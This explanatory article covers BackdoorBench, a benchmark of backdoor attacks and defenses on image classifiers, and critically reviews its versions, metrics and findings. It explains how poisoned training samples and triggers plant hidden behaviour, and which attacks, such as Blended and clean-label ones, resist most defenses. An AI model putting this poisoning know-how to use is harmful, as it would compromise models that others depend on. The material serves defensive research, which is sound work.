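# Baoyuan Wu's BackdoorBench after 2022: later versions, analysis tools and findings

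## Backdoor attacks and the 2022 benchmark

BackdoorBench is an open-source benchmark for backdoor attacks on image classifiers and defenses against them. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. Baoyuan Wu's group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, released the benchmark in 2022 and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Wu, Chen and colleagues, *BackdoorBench*, 2022). The group has since expanded it several times, most recently in a 2025 journal article.

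### How a backdoor works

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker takes 5,000 of the training images, paints a white three-by-three-pixel square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes all their labels to "airplane". Each altered image is called a poisoned sample, and the share of poisoned samples in the training set, here 10%, is called the poisoning ratio. Someone then trains a classifier on the whole set. Most of the images are unaltered, so the network still learns to tell frogs from trucks. But images with the white square are almost always labelled "airplane", whatever else they show, so the network also learns to associate the square with that label.

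Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, ran this experiment with PreAct-ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network. The backdoored model classified 91.32% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.90% for the same network trained without poisoned data. When the square was added, it classified 95.03% of the test images as airplanes. A buyer who tested the model only on ordinary images would see a slightly mediocre classifier but would not detect the backdoor.

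The method goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considered the risk to customers who pay someone else to train their networks. Gu and colleagues first used a single bright pixel in the corner of handwritten digits as the trigger, then turned to traffic signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, their network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

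### Kinds of attack

The attacker in *BadNets* runs the training and may change anything about it. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed that an attacker can succeed by only adding images to the training data, without knowing the model or the rest of the data. About 50 poisoned faces in a set of roughly 600,000 images gave a success rate above 90%. BackdoorBench likewise separates attackers who control only the data from those who also control training and can therefore fit the trigger and the model's weights to each other.

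Attacks also differ in their triggers. The white square is the same on every image, but other attacks compute a different change for each image, so a defense that searches for a common pattern has less to find.

Anyone who inspects the training set may also notice a wrong label, such as a frog labelled "airplane". Label-consistent attacks, also called clean-label attacks, avoid this by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Every label is then correct, but the model still learns to associate the trigger with the class. The attacker therefore cannot poison more images than the target class contains.

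The 2022 version implements eight attacks.

| Attack | Trigger | Attacker controls | Trigger across images | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small patch with a fixed pattern and position | Data | Same | Changed |
| Blended | A whole picture mixed faintly into the image | Data | Same | Changed |
| SIG | A wave pattern over the whole image | Data | Same | Kept |
| Label-consistent (LC) | A patch, combined with small perturbations that make target-class images resemble another class to a clean model | Data | Same | Kept |
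| Low-frequency (LF) | A smooth pattern without the sharp traces that give other triggers away | Data | Same | Changed |
| SSBA | A short string that a neural network hides in the image | Data | Different | Changed |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the image | Data and training | Different | Changed |
| Input-Aware | A pattern that a second network generates for each image | Data and training | Different | Changed |

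The Blended attack comes from Chen and colleagues, who compute the poisoned image as αk + (1 − α)x, where x is the original image, k is the picture mixed in and α is the mixing strength. BackdoorBench uses their Hello Kitty drawing with α = 0.2. WaNet applies the same warping function to every image, but the pixels it changes depend on the image, which is why it is marked "different" in the table.

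### Where a defense can act

In the extended *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) group defenses by the stage at which they are applied. Before training, a defender can search the data for poisoned samples and remove them. During training, the defender can change the procedure to prevent a backdoor from forming. After training, the defender can try to detect a backdoor in the finished model or remove it. At inference, when the model is in use, the defender can leave the backdoor in place and reject or repair suspicious inputs.

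The nine defenses in the 2022 benchmark cover only the middle of this list. Two of them act during training. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) uses the fact that a network fits poisoned samples faster than clean ones. It isolates the samples whose loss falls fastest, then trains the model to unlearn them. Decoupling-based defense (DBD) first trains most of the network without labels, so that false labels cannot make it group poisoned images together.

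Wu and colleagues class the other seven as post-training defenses:

- Fine-tuning (FT) continues training on a small set of clean images.
- Fine-pruning (FP) first deletes neurons that stay quiet on clean images, then fine-tunes.
- Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher for the original.
- Neural cleanse (NC) searches for a small pattern that sends every image to one class, and uses it to repair the model.
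- Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) deletes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their weights.
- Activation clustering (AC) and spectral signatures look for poisoned samples in the trained model's internal representations, remove them and retrain from scratch.

### Three measures

Clean accuracy (C-Acc) is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Robust accuracy (R-Acc), which the 2022 paper introduced, is the share of triggered test images that it still assigns to their true class.

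ASR and R-Acc cannot add up to more than 1. Here f(x′) is the model's answer to a triggered image x′, y is the true class and t is the target class. ASR is the share of triggered images with f(x′) = t, and R-Acc is the share with f(x′) = y. The model gives one answer per image, so if y and t differ, no image can count toward both. This requires a test set without images of the target class, since if the target were "airplane", a triggered airplane classified as "airplane" would count toward both. The benchmark's numbers are consistent with such a test set, because broken CIFAR-10 models that give the same non-target answer to every image have an R-Acc of 11.11%, which is one class in nine.

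If ASR and R-Acc add up to less than 1, the remainder is the share of triggered images assigned to a third class, neither the attacker's target nor the correct one. R-Acc is useful because ASR alone doesn't reveal these errors. In the supplement's results for LC at a 10% ratio, fine-pruning cuts ASR from 99.92% to 0.44%, but R-Acc reaches only 13.32%. About 86% of the triggered images therefore still get a wrong label, though not the attacker's.

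### Why the group built a benchmark

Wu is an associate professor who works on machine learning security and was a researcher at Tencent AI Lab from 2016 to 2020. Wu and colleagues argue that by 2022 the field had become an arms race in which each new method relied on some observation about backdoors and the next one broke it. Papers usually compared a new method with few earlier ones, on few models and datasets. They also made different assumptions about what the attacker could do, and their methods were hard to reimplement. Readers could not tell whether a defense worked in general or only against the attacks its inventors had picked. In the later preprint, Wu and colleagues write of "unfair comparisons or unreliable conclusions".

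Before BackdoorBench, the TrojanZoo benchmark already had 8 attacks and 14 defenses. Wu's group put more weight on how results change with the poisoning ratio and the number of classes. It also chose only methods that it could reproduce easily, and left out those with many settings or heuristic steps. That keeps the comparison clean, but the benchmark doesn't cover more intricate methods. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026) still builds on version 1 of the code.

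### The 8,000 evaluations

The 2022 version combines 8 attacks and 9 defenses with 5 poisoning ratios (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%), 5 network architectures and 4 datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the German traffic-sign set GTSRB, and Tiny ImageNet). The stated total of 8,000 pairs of evaluations is correct if "no defense" counts as a tenth case (8 × 10 × 5 × 5 × 4). The 9 defenses alone give 7,200 (8 × 9 × 5 × 5 × 4). The other 800 would be evaluations of undefended attacks, which are useful as baselines but aren't really attack-defense pairs.

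Even then, some cells in the 8,000-cell grid are empty. Wu and colleagues give no results for ANP on the VGG-19 network, because their variant of it lacks a type of layer that ANP needs, and they exclude DBD on the same network as unstable. These omissions remove 320 cells. LC and SIG also can't reach a poisoning ratio of 5% or 10% on CIFAR-100, because they poison images from only one class and each class has 500 training images, or 1% of the set.

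The group took settings from the original papers where it could and held them fixed rather than tuning each method for each cell. It did this partly to limit the work and partly because a defender in practice can't know the best setting, so it considered sensitivity to settings a weakness. This is reasonable, but it can make a method look worse than it is. For example, raising ANP's pruning threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered ASR from 38.08% to 2.17% against a one-pixel BadNets trigger.

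### What the first version found

The NeurIPS paper's overview says that most defenses weaken the backdoor without much harm to clean accuracy for PreAct-ResNet18 at a 5% poisoning ratio. The results support the claim about clean accuracy better than the claim about weakening the backdoor. In the full CIFAR-10 results for that setting, fine-tuning leaves ASR above 87% for six of the eight attacks. The paper's section on architectures also reports that most defenses fail on this network, with ANP as the exception. ANP reduces ASR to 12% or less for every attack, but lowers clean accuracy by up to nine points.

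Without a defense, a higher poisoning ratio generally makes an attack stronger. The ASR of BadNets, for example, rises from 1.23% at a ratio of 0.1% to 95.03% at 10%. With a defense, a higher ratio can make the attack weaker. After fine-tuning, SIG still has an ASR of 96.42% at a 5% ratio, but only 2.37% at 10%. Wu and colleagues explain that a higher ratio makes poisoned samples stand out more, which a defense can exploit. For example, ABL isolates 500 suspicious training images. Against LC on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 was poisoned at a 5% ratio, while all of them were at 10%.

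At the top ratio, LC and SIG mark every airplane in the CIFAR-10 training set, because each class has 5,000 images, exactly 10% of the set. The network is therefore trained on no unmarked airplanes, and its clean accuracy before any defense drops from over 93% to about 84.5%, close to what one would expect if it had stopped recognising ordinary airplanes. Fine-tuning on clean images supplies the missing examples and raises clean accuracy to nearly 91%. Part of the reversal may therefore be peculiar to this boundary case. It can't explain all of the reversal, because Input-Aware has no such ceiling, yet its attack success rate after fine-tuning falls from 89.34% at a 5% ratio to 1.72% at 10%. Blended barely changes, so the reversal depends heavily on the attack.

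The main results use a single random seed, but this is a smaller concern because the group repeated the poisoning-ratio experiment with five seeds and found the same trends. The exceptions were ABL at low ratios and NC, whose search for a trigger sometimes fails.

Defenses also restore the correct answer more often on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB than on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the number of classes, but clean accuracy seems at least as good an explanation. The unpoisoned network classifies only 57.28% of Tiny ImageNet correctly, and a defense can hardly exceed that. GTSRB, where defenses do better, has 43 classes but 98.46% clean accuracy.

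Attack success also depends on the network's architecture. BadNets, LC, SSBA and WaNet largely fail to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3, where BadNets reaches an ASR of just 9.51% even at a 10% poisoning ratio. This may be because the network learned little overall, rather than because its design resists backdoors. The group trained all networks from scratch without the usual refinements, and EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.69% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10.

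### What it left unexplained

The supplement reports several observations without establishing their cause. Networks learn the backdoor within a few epochs (passes through the training data), well before they master the ordinary task. Wu and colleagues traced this to the gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, which are larger and more consistent for poisoned samples early in training. Why the gradients differ in this way remains an open question. Networks also forget poisoned samples more often than clean ones between epochs when the poisoning ratio is low, and less often when it is high.

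Vision transformers, a newer family of networks, proved as vulnerable as convolutional ones and harder to repair. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate of BadNets from 94.11% to 8.81%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 94.58% to 42.00%. The group reused its settings for convolutional networks in these tests, so it is unclear whether the defense or the settings failed.

Perhaps the oddest result is that a backdoor can respond to triggers it was never trained on, which the group calls trigger generalization. A model trained on a very faint Blended picture also reacts to stronger versions of it, but one trained on a strong version does not readily react to fainter ones. Models with an SSBA backdoor are likely to respond to many other strings of the same length. Some researchers have proposed using backdoors to mark ownership of models and datasets, but such a mark proves little if someone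 else's trigger also activates it.

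## Version 2.0 and the analysis tools, 2023 to 2025

Wu's group released version 2.0 of BackdoorBench on 12 April 2023, with more methods, more analysis tools and reworked code. In an invited workshop talk, *Recent Advances in Backdoor Defense and Benchmark*, Wu (2023) gave interim totals of more than 30 methods and 10,000 attack-defense pairs. A preprint on the expansion appeared in January 2024 but has since been withdrawn. A fuller preprint with the same title followed in July. The *International Journal of Computer Vision* accepted the paper in March 2025 and published the 88-page article in August. The article's abstract gives only totals, so the details below come from the July 2024 preprint.

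| Version | Attacks | Defenses | Pairs evaluated | Analysis tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper, 2022 | 8 | 9 | 8,000 | 5 |
| Preprint, January 2024 | 16 | 27 | 11,492 | 18 |
| Preprint, July 2024 | 20 | 32 | 11,492 | 18 |
| Journal article, August 2025 | 20 | 32 | 11,492 | 23 |
| Public code repository | 16 | 28 | – | 18 |

### What the counts include

The repository's list is missing four of the 20 attacks (Adap-Blend, TaCT, BELT and Marksman) and three of the defenses, all detection methods (FREAK, AEVA and SCALE-UP). Wu and colleagues count 32 defenses, but they count a detector called STRIP twice, once for checking training data and once for checking inputs to a finished model, so there are 31 distinct methods. The BackdoorBench repository has 30 defense entries, but STRIP and spectral signatures each appear twice, which leaves 28.

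BackdoorBench implements 20 attacks and 32 defenses, but the full evaluation covered far fewer. In January 2024, Wu and colleagues reported that it tested 12 attacks against 16 defenses. The total stayed at 11,492 pairs while the group added four attacks and five defenses. The journal abstract describes "comprehensive evaluations of the implemented algorithms", which readers could easily take to mean all of them.

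Even the smaller grid is incomplete, as the evaluation covers about three quarters of the 15,360 possible combinations of 12 attacks, 16 defenses, 5 poisoning ratios, 4 models and 4 datasets. Some gaps are unavoidable because LC and SIG still can't reach high poisoning ratios on datasets with many classes. ANP and two newer pruning methods, EP and BNP, need batch normalization layers, which ConvNeXt and vision transformers lack in their standard form.

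The repository supports eight architectures, but the later evaluation uses four: PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Only PreAct-ResNet18 was also in the 2022 evaluation. VGG19-BN adds batch normalization to VGG-19, so ANP now works on it. The later evaluation omits EfficientNet-B3, so its results can't explain why several attacks failed on that architecture in 2022. The four datasets did not change.

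In the journal abstract, Wu and colleagues count 23 analysis tools but name none of them. The preprint, the repository and the online documentation all list the same 18, and none identifies the other five.

### New methods and code

Several of the twelve added attacks use changes that can pass for ordinary features of a photograph. ReFool adds a reflection, BppAttack reduces the number of colours, and FTrojan alters the image's frequencies. Marksman lets the attacker choose the target class when using the trigger, instead of fixing it during training. Many defenses assume that poisoned and clean images are represented differently inside the network, and Adap-Blend is designed to violate that assumption.

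The new defenses include more ways to choose which neurons to prune and more elaborate kinds of fine-tuning. More significantly, the benchmark now covers the stages before training and at inference, mainly with detectors of poisoned samples. STRIP, for example, blends an image with other images and checks how much the predictions vary. The prediction for an ordinary image soon changes, but a trigger that survives the blending keeps producing the target class. TeCo corrupts an image with noise, blur and other distortions, and compares how soon each one changes the prediction. SCAn, Beatrix and SPECTRE look for unusual patterns in the network's activations, the values its neurons produce for an image.

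"Before training" describes some of these detectors only loosely. They need activations from a network, so a defender may have to train one on the suspect data, remove the images the detector flags, and train again. The repository lists spectral signatures, a post-training defense in the 2022 version, among the detectors for training data.

The group reorganised the code around these tasks. To add a data-poisoning attack, a user writes a function that turns a clean image into a triggered one. The code picks the images to poison, changes their labels where necessary and builds the dataset. For attacks that control training, separate code learns the trigger and the model together. The code groups defenses by what the defender has. With a suspect dataset, the defender can look for poisoned samples, locate the trigger or train in a way that blocks the backdoor. With a suspect model and a few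 clean images, the defender can test for a backdoor, look for the neurons involved or try to remove it. The group also added two combined scores to the evaluation code, the defense effectiveness rate (DER) and the robust improvement rate (RIR), which weigh a defense's gains against the clean accuracy it loses.

The BackdoorBench (2023) documentation has tutorials for building a dataset, an attack or a defense, and the website's leaderboard shows the result of every evaluated pair. In the model zoo, users select a dataset, architecture, attack, defense and poisoning ratio, then download the model with its poisoned training and test images. They can test a new defense on the same backdoored models as everyone else without training those models first. The website guarantees "high reproducibility" on this basis. That depends on the files staying online, and one of the repository's links to the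 models has already stopped working and been replaced.

### Maps of images inside the network

The 18 tools analyze the images, the model or its results. Many need only a saved attack and a sample of images, by default 5,000 from the poisoned training set, according to BackdoorBench's *Analysis Tools*.

t-SNE and UMAP show how a network groups images. At a chosen layer, each image produces a long list of numbers, its features. Both methods place every image on a flat map so that images with similar features mostly end up close together. The user can colour the poisoned images and see whether they form a separate cluster. UMAP is much faster and can therefore handle more images.

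The maps reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which distorts the data, so the size of a cluster or the distance between two clusters may mean little, and other settings can produce a different map. A model may also be backdoored even if its map shows no poisoned cluster, since attacks such as Adap-Blend are designed to prevent one from forming.

### Contributions of pixels and frequencies

Grad-CAM and Shapley values both produce heat maps showing which parts of an image contributed to a prediction. For a BadNets image, the heat map would ideally highlight the white square that serves as the trigger.

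Grad-CAM uses gradients of the logit, the model's raw score for a class. These gradients measure how much the score would change if its inputs changed slightly. The benchmark's code instead implements FullGrad, a variant that combines gradients from all layers. Because gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, they may not predict the effect of removing the whole trigger.

Shapley values address removal more directly. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players according to what each one adds. Here the players are pixels. If v(S) is the class score when the model sees only the set of pixels S, the value of pixel i is

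φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of pixels and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is what the pixel adds to that set, and the first is the weight that makes the sum an average over all orders of adding pixels. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels and more than 10³⁰⁰ such sets, so any program has to estimate the result. It also has to fill the hidden pixels with something, such as grey or a blur, and the choice affects the answer.

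Wu's group introduced a third heat map of its own, the frequency saliency map. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, while high frequencies carry sharp edges and fine texture. In the 2022 supplement, Wu and colleagues convert an image x into its frequencies x̃ with a Fourier transform and ask how much each one affects the score f_s for class s. For the frequency (u, v) in colour channel c of an image H pixels high and W wide, the answer is

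∂f_s/∂x̃(u, v, c) = Σ_h Σ_w [∂f_s/∂x(h, w, c)] · e^{2πi(uh/H + vw/W)}.

They then average over the colour channels and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The formula amounts to a Fourier transform of the ordinary pixel gradient, so the map adds no information to the gradient, but it can reveal patterns that are hard to see pixel by pixel. The published steps leave out the conversion of the gradients from complex to real numbers, which the code must do before rescaling because complex numbers have no largest or smallest value.

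The group tried the map on models with a 5% poisoning ratio. Most of the backdoored models relied on high frequencies, but the one attacked with LF, whose trigger is smooth, relied more on low ones. SSBA and WaNet images look alike, yet their maps differed clearly. After fine-tuning removed a BadNets backdoor, low frequencies regained influence, and Wu and colleagues take this as an explanation of why fine-tuning works there. Single poisoned images chosen at random are weak evidence for that conclusion. Rescaling also sets the strongest frequency in every map to 1, so the maps can't show whether overall sensitivity rose or fell.

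### Responses of single neurons

The neuron activation tool averages each neuron's activation over a batch of images, so that a user can compare clean images with poisoned ones. Trigger activation change instead compares each image with its own triggered copy. For neuron j it is

TAC(j) = (1/N) Σ |a_j(x_i′) − a_j(x_i)|,

where x_i is one of N images, x_i′ is the same image with the trigger and a_j is the neuron's activation. Here is the calculation for one neuron and four images, with invented numbers:

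| Image | Without trigger | With trigger | Change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 0.2 | 2.2 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| Truck | 0.6 | 2.1 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cat | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ship | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.8 | 1.8 | +1.0 | 1.25 |

The difference between the two average activations is 1.0. The trigger activation change is 1.25, because the fall for the ship also counts as a response. The two measures differ more for a neuron that rises by 2 on half the images and falls by 2 on the other half. Its average activation stays the same, but its trigger activation change is 2.

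Both tools need poisoned images, and trigger activation change needs each image both with and without the trigger, so they suit a researcher who planted the backdoor but not a buyer who only suspects one. Raw activation changes are hard to compare between neurons, because a neuron with large activations on all images can change a lot without being specific to the trigger.

Two other tools show what a neuron responds to. The activated-images tool ranks the images in a dataset by how strongly they activate the neuron and puts a red title on the poisoned ones. The top few images reveal little about how the neuron responds to the rest. A related tool counts the classes among the top images, and the group later used the same ranking idea in the backdoor activation ratio (BAR), a score for whole layers. Feature visualization, the second tool, needs no dataset. It changes a synthetic image step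 by step to increase the neuron's activation, and the result may resemble the trigger or be a texture that nobody can interpret.

### Why a separate cluster does not identify the cause

If t-SNE shows the poisoned images in a separate cluster, the map still doesn't show which neurons separated them, because it combines all the features of a layer. Trigger activation change can identify the neurons that respond most to the trigger, but those neurons don't necessarily cause the misclassification. One might detect any bright corner and have almost no influence on the prediction. Another, near the output, might become active because earlier layers have already pushed the image towards "airplane", and real airplanes would activate it too.

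To find the cause, a researcher has to intervene, for example by holding a neuron at its usual value for clean images and measuring the attack success rate again. The neuron probably helps carry the backdoor if the rate falls, clean accuracy holds, and doing the same to other neurons has no such effect. If the rate doesn't change, the neuron may still be involved, because other neurons can carry the same signal.

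Pruning is a crude intervention of this kind. In the July preprint, Wu and colleagues use t-SNE to compare ANP's effect on models attacked with SIG. At a 5% poisoning ratio, ANP removed 328 neurons and the poisoned images stayed clustered. At 10%, it removed 466 and the cluster broke up. This is better evidence than a single map, but it doesn't show which neurons mattered. The models also trained on different data, so the number of pruned neurons may not explain the difference.

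### Sensitivity and the shape of the loss

A neuron's Lipschitz constant can be computed without any images. The constant L limits how much the neuron's output can change when its input changes: |g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖ for any two inputs x and z. For a neuron that only takes a weighted sum, the smallest such L is the Euclidean norm of its weight vector. CLP, one of the new defenses, prunes neurons with high constants, since a trigger that makes a small change to an image needs neurons that react strongly. But L is only an upper limit, so a high value shows that a neuron could react strongly to something, which may be an ordinary feature of an image class such as frogs.

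The last two model tools examine the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The loss-landscape tool picks two random directions for changing the weights, recalculates the loss at many points along them and plots the results as a surface. PreAct-ResNet18 has roughly 11 million weights, so the surface covers only a tiny part of the possible changes and could easily miss a narrow region of low loss.

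The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measure more systematically how sharply the loss curves in different directions. A large maximum eigenvalue means that some small change to the weights would raise the loss quickly. The full matrix for 11 million weights would have about 120 trillion entries, so the group uses the PyHessian package to estimate the distribution of eigenvalues from 1,024 images. The usual interpretation of the eigenvalues assumes that training has settled at a minimum, which is not true for poisoned images once a defense has changed the model.

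### How visible the triggers are

Wu and colleagues used the image-quality tool to compare how well different attacks hide their triggers. They applied seven measures:

- SSIM compares each poisoned image with its original for similarity in brightness, contrast and structure. Higher is better for the attacker.
- FID compares the poisoned images as a group with clean images of the target class, using features from a separate network. Lower is better.
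- BRISQUE estimates the quality of an image on its own, from statistics that natural photographs usually share. Lower is better.
- Four scores use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to rate quality, noisiness, naturalness and how real an image looks. Higher is better.

For most attacks, the poisoned images scored close to clean ones, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the attacks are stealthy. The two that stood out were LF and Input-Aware. LF scored badly on FID. Its trigger starts as a single pattern that makes a clean model misclassify many images, and the attacker then filters out the high frequencies, but nothing in the procedure keeps the poisoned image close to the original. Input-Aware showed a large loss of quality because a network generates its triggers without any specific penalty for visibility. The 2022 settings do include a "mask density" of 0.032, which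 would confine the trigger to about 33 of an image's 1,024 pixels, but they don't limit how conspicuous those pixels can be.

Good scores are weaker evidence of stealth than the group suggests. The white square in BadNets covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, under 1% of the image, so it can barely affect a measure of overall similarity, yet a person would spot it at once. FID has a different problem because it compares poisoned images with images of the target class. A poisoned frog image labelled "airplane" differs from real airplane images mainly because it shows a frog, while LC and SIG have an advantage because their poisoned images already show airplanes. This makes FID a poor way to compare label-changing attacks with clean-label ones, but it can't explain why LF stands out, since BadNets and Blended change labels too.

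## The journal evaluation of attacks and defenses, 2024 to 2025

The expanded evaluation of 12 attacks and 16 defenses covers 11,492 of the 15,360 possible attack-defense pairs. Wu and colleagues also ran the attacks without any defense, which would bring the possible total to 16,320. They do not explain why the evaluation covers fewer. The July preprint omits the number from the sentence that should state the total: "Totally we have pairs of evaluations."

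### The missing pairs

Two known limits probably explain part of the gap. One is that ANP, EP and BNP need batch normalization, which removes 1,440 pairs from the grid (3 defenses × 2 models × 12 attacks × 5 ratios × 4 datasets).

The other limit is the size of the target class, which caps the poisoning ratio of LC and SIG. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives 0.005 as the ceiling for clean-label poisoning on Tiny ImageNet, because one class makes up 0.5% of the dataset. Ratios of 1%, 5% and 10% are therefore impossible there. Ratios of 5% and 10% are also impossible on CIFAR-100, and on GTSRB for a target class of average size. If LC and SIG are the only clean-label attacks among the 12, this limit removes 896 pairs, 84 of which the first limit also removes.

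Together the two limits account for 2,252 of the 3,868 missing pairs, or 2,308 of 4,828 if the reported total includes undefended models. The rest may be runs that failed, gave unstable results or needed too much computation, but that is a guess. Averages from the leaderboard can be misleading because two defenses may have been tested against different sets of attacks. A fair comparison uses only the settings in which both have a result.

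### Two scores for a defense

The defense effectiveness rate (DER), which members of the group introduced in 2023 with a fine-tuning defense called FT-SAM, combines the fall in attack success with the loss of clean accuracy:

DER = [max(0, ASR before − ASR after) − max(0, C-Acc before − C-Acc after) + 1] / 2.

The robust improvement rate (RIR) is new in the expanded benchmark. It replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy:

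RIR = [max(0, R-Acc after − R-Acc before) − max(0, C-Acc before − C-Acc after) + 1] / 2.

Suppose a backdoored CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93%, an ASR of 95% and a robust accuracy of 5%. The table gives both scores for three invented outcomes.

| Outcome | C-Acc | ASR | R-Acc | DER | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defense that works fairly well | 90% | 5% | 60% | 0.935 | 0.76 |
| No change at all | 93% | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
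| A broken model that gives every image the same non-target label | 10% | 0% | 11% | 0.56 | 0.115 |

In the first row, ASR falls by 0.90 and clean accuracy by 0.03, so DER is (0.90 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.935. Robust accuracy rises by 0.55, so RIR is (0.55 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.76. RIR is lower because the model now assigns 35% of the triggered images to a class that is neither the attacker's target nor the correct one.

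A defense that does nothing gets a DER of 0.5, so 0.6 is a poor result even though it looks middling. The broken model also scores above 0.5, because removing the backdoor raises its DER more than losing nearly all its abilities lowers it. RIR reveals that failure, but the preprint's overview of results uses DER and omits RIR.

DER also depends on how strong the attack was before the defense. A defense can't remove more attack success than there is, so DER can't exceed (1 + ASR before defense) / 2. In the 2022 results, BadNets at a 0.1% poisoning ratio had an ASR of 1.23%. Even a perfect defense against it would score 0.506, about the same as a useless defense against a strong attack. A low DER is therefore evidence that a backdoor is hard to remove only if the ASR was high before the defense.

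### Results at a 5% poisoning ratio

The overview covers PreAct-ResNet18 at a 5% poisoning ratio. Most defenses leave clean accuracy close to that of the undefended model. As in 2022, Wu and colleagues conclude that most defenses weaken the backdoor, but they cite only clean accuracy as evidence.

Blended keeps a low DER under most defenses on all four datasets, while most defenses remove BadNets easily. The cap on DER can't explain this, since Blended is a strong attack without a defense. In later tests with the benchmark's code, its ASR at a 5% ratio was 100% or just below on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The preprint doesn't explain Blended's persistence, but one plausible reason is that its trigger covers the whole image, which defeats a defense such as NC that looks for a small pattern. Since even an attack from 2017 resists most defenses, success against BadNets alone is weak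 evidence that a new defense works well.

Defenses restore true labels less often on some datasets than on others. The share of triggered images that end up in neither the true class nor the target class is smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The number of classes rises in the same order (10, 43, 100 and 200). Accuracy on clean images in unpoisoned models gives almost the same order, and in 2022 it looked like an equally good explanation. The exception is GTSRB, where this accuracy is higher than on CIFAR-10 (98.11% against 93.65%) but defenses restore fewer labels. This favours the number of classes as the explanation, though it is a single comparison between two very different datasets. Varying the number of classes within one dataset would be a better test.

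DER drops sharply for most defenses on Tiny ImageNet, probably because many of them leave ASR high. Settings chosen on smaller datasets may be part of the reason, though ABL worked well on Tiny ImageNet against every attack in the 2022 tests. Low clean accuracy can't explain the drop, because a model that starts at 57.81% has less accuracy to lose, which raises DER. The broken model from the table would score about 0.69 on Tiny ImageNet. Weak attacks could lower DER, but Wu and colleagues found in 2022 that BadNets was much stronger on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 or GTSRB because its trigger was larger.

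Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test defenses on larger datasets. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The expanded grid doesn't include the full ImageNet, although the group showed in 2022 that BadNets and Blended work on it with only 0.1% of the images poisoned.

### Why more poison can help the defender

The 2022 paper had already found that some attacks become much less effective against a defense when the attacker poisons more images. The preprint investigates why, one defense at a time, on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18.

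| Defenses | ASR as the poisoning ratio rises | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| AC, spectral signatures, DBD, D-BR, D-ST, CLP | Keeps rising in most cases | Filters miss more poisoned samples; CLP has more neurons to find |
| FT, FP, NAD, NC | Rises, then falls sharply | Fine-tuning changes the model more |
| ANP, I-BAU | Low throughout, except for a few attacks | A stronger backdoor is easier to locate |
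| ABL | Can fall at high ratios | Poisoned samples stand out more by their loss |
| EP, BNP | Differs from attack to attack | The activation patterns they rely on vary |

D-BR and D-ST identify poisoned samples by how much their features change when the image is transformed. I-BAU searches for small changes to images that fool the model, then trains the model to resist them.

For the four defenses based on fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues examined LC at ratios of 5% and 10%. Fine-tuning changed the average activations of neurons on poisoned images much more at 10%. Before tuning, the backdoored model's accuracy on the defender's clean images was 99% at the 5% ratio and 92% at 10%. With so few errors to correct at 5%, fine-tuning hardly changes the weights and the backdoor stays. The additional errors at 10% lead to larger weight changes, which can also disrupt the backdoor.

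The mechanism makes sense, but LC is an awkward attack for demonstrating it, because at a 10% poisoning rate it leaves no unmarked airplanes in the training set. Airplanes make up about a tenth of the tuning images, so failing on most of them would alone lower accuracy to roughly 90%. The drop from 99% to 92% may have little to do with heavy poisoning in general. The same measurement on Input-Aware, which leaves no such gap in the training data, would be a better test.

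ABL's success depends on its first step, which isolates 500 suspicious images. Against LC at a 5% poisoning ratio, it isolated none of the 2,500 poisoned images in the training set because their loss didn't stand out. At 10%, the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images was wider. At 0.1%, the small number of poisoned images is also a problem. The training set contains only 50, so at least 450 of the 500 isolated images must be clean, and ABL then trains the model to unlearn these clean images too.

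Wu and colleagues also interpret ANP's heavier pruning of the SIG model at the 10% poisoning ratio as a sign that a stronger backdoor is easier to detect. However, SIG is the other clean-label attack, so at that ratio it too had added its trigger to every airplane image.

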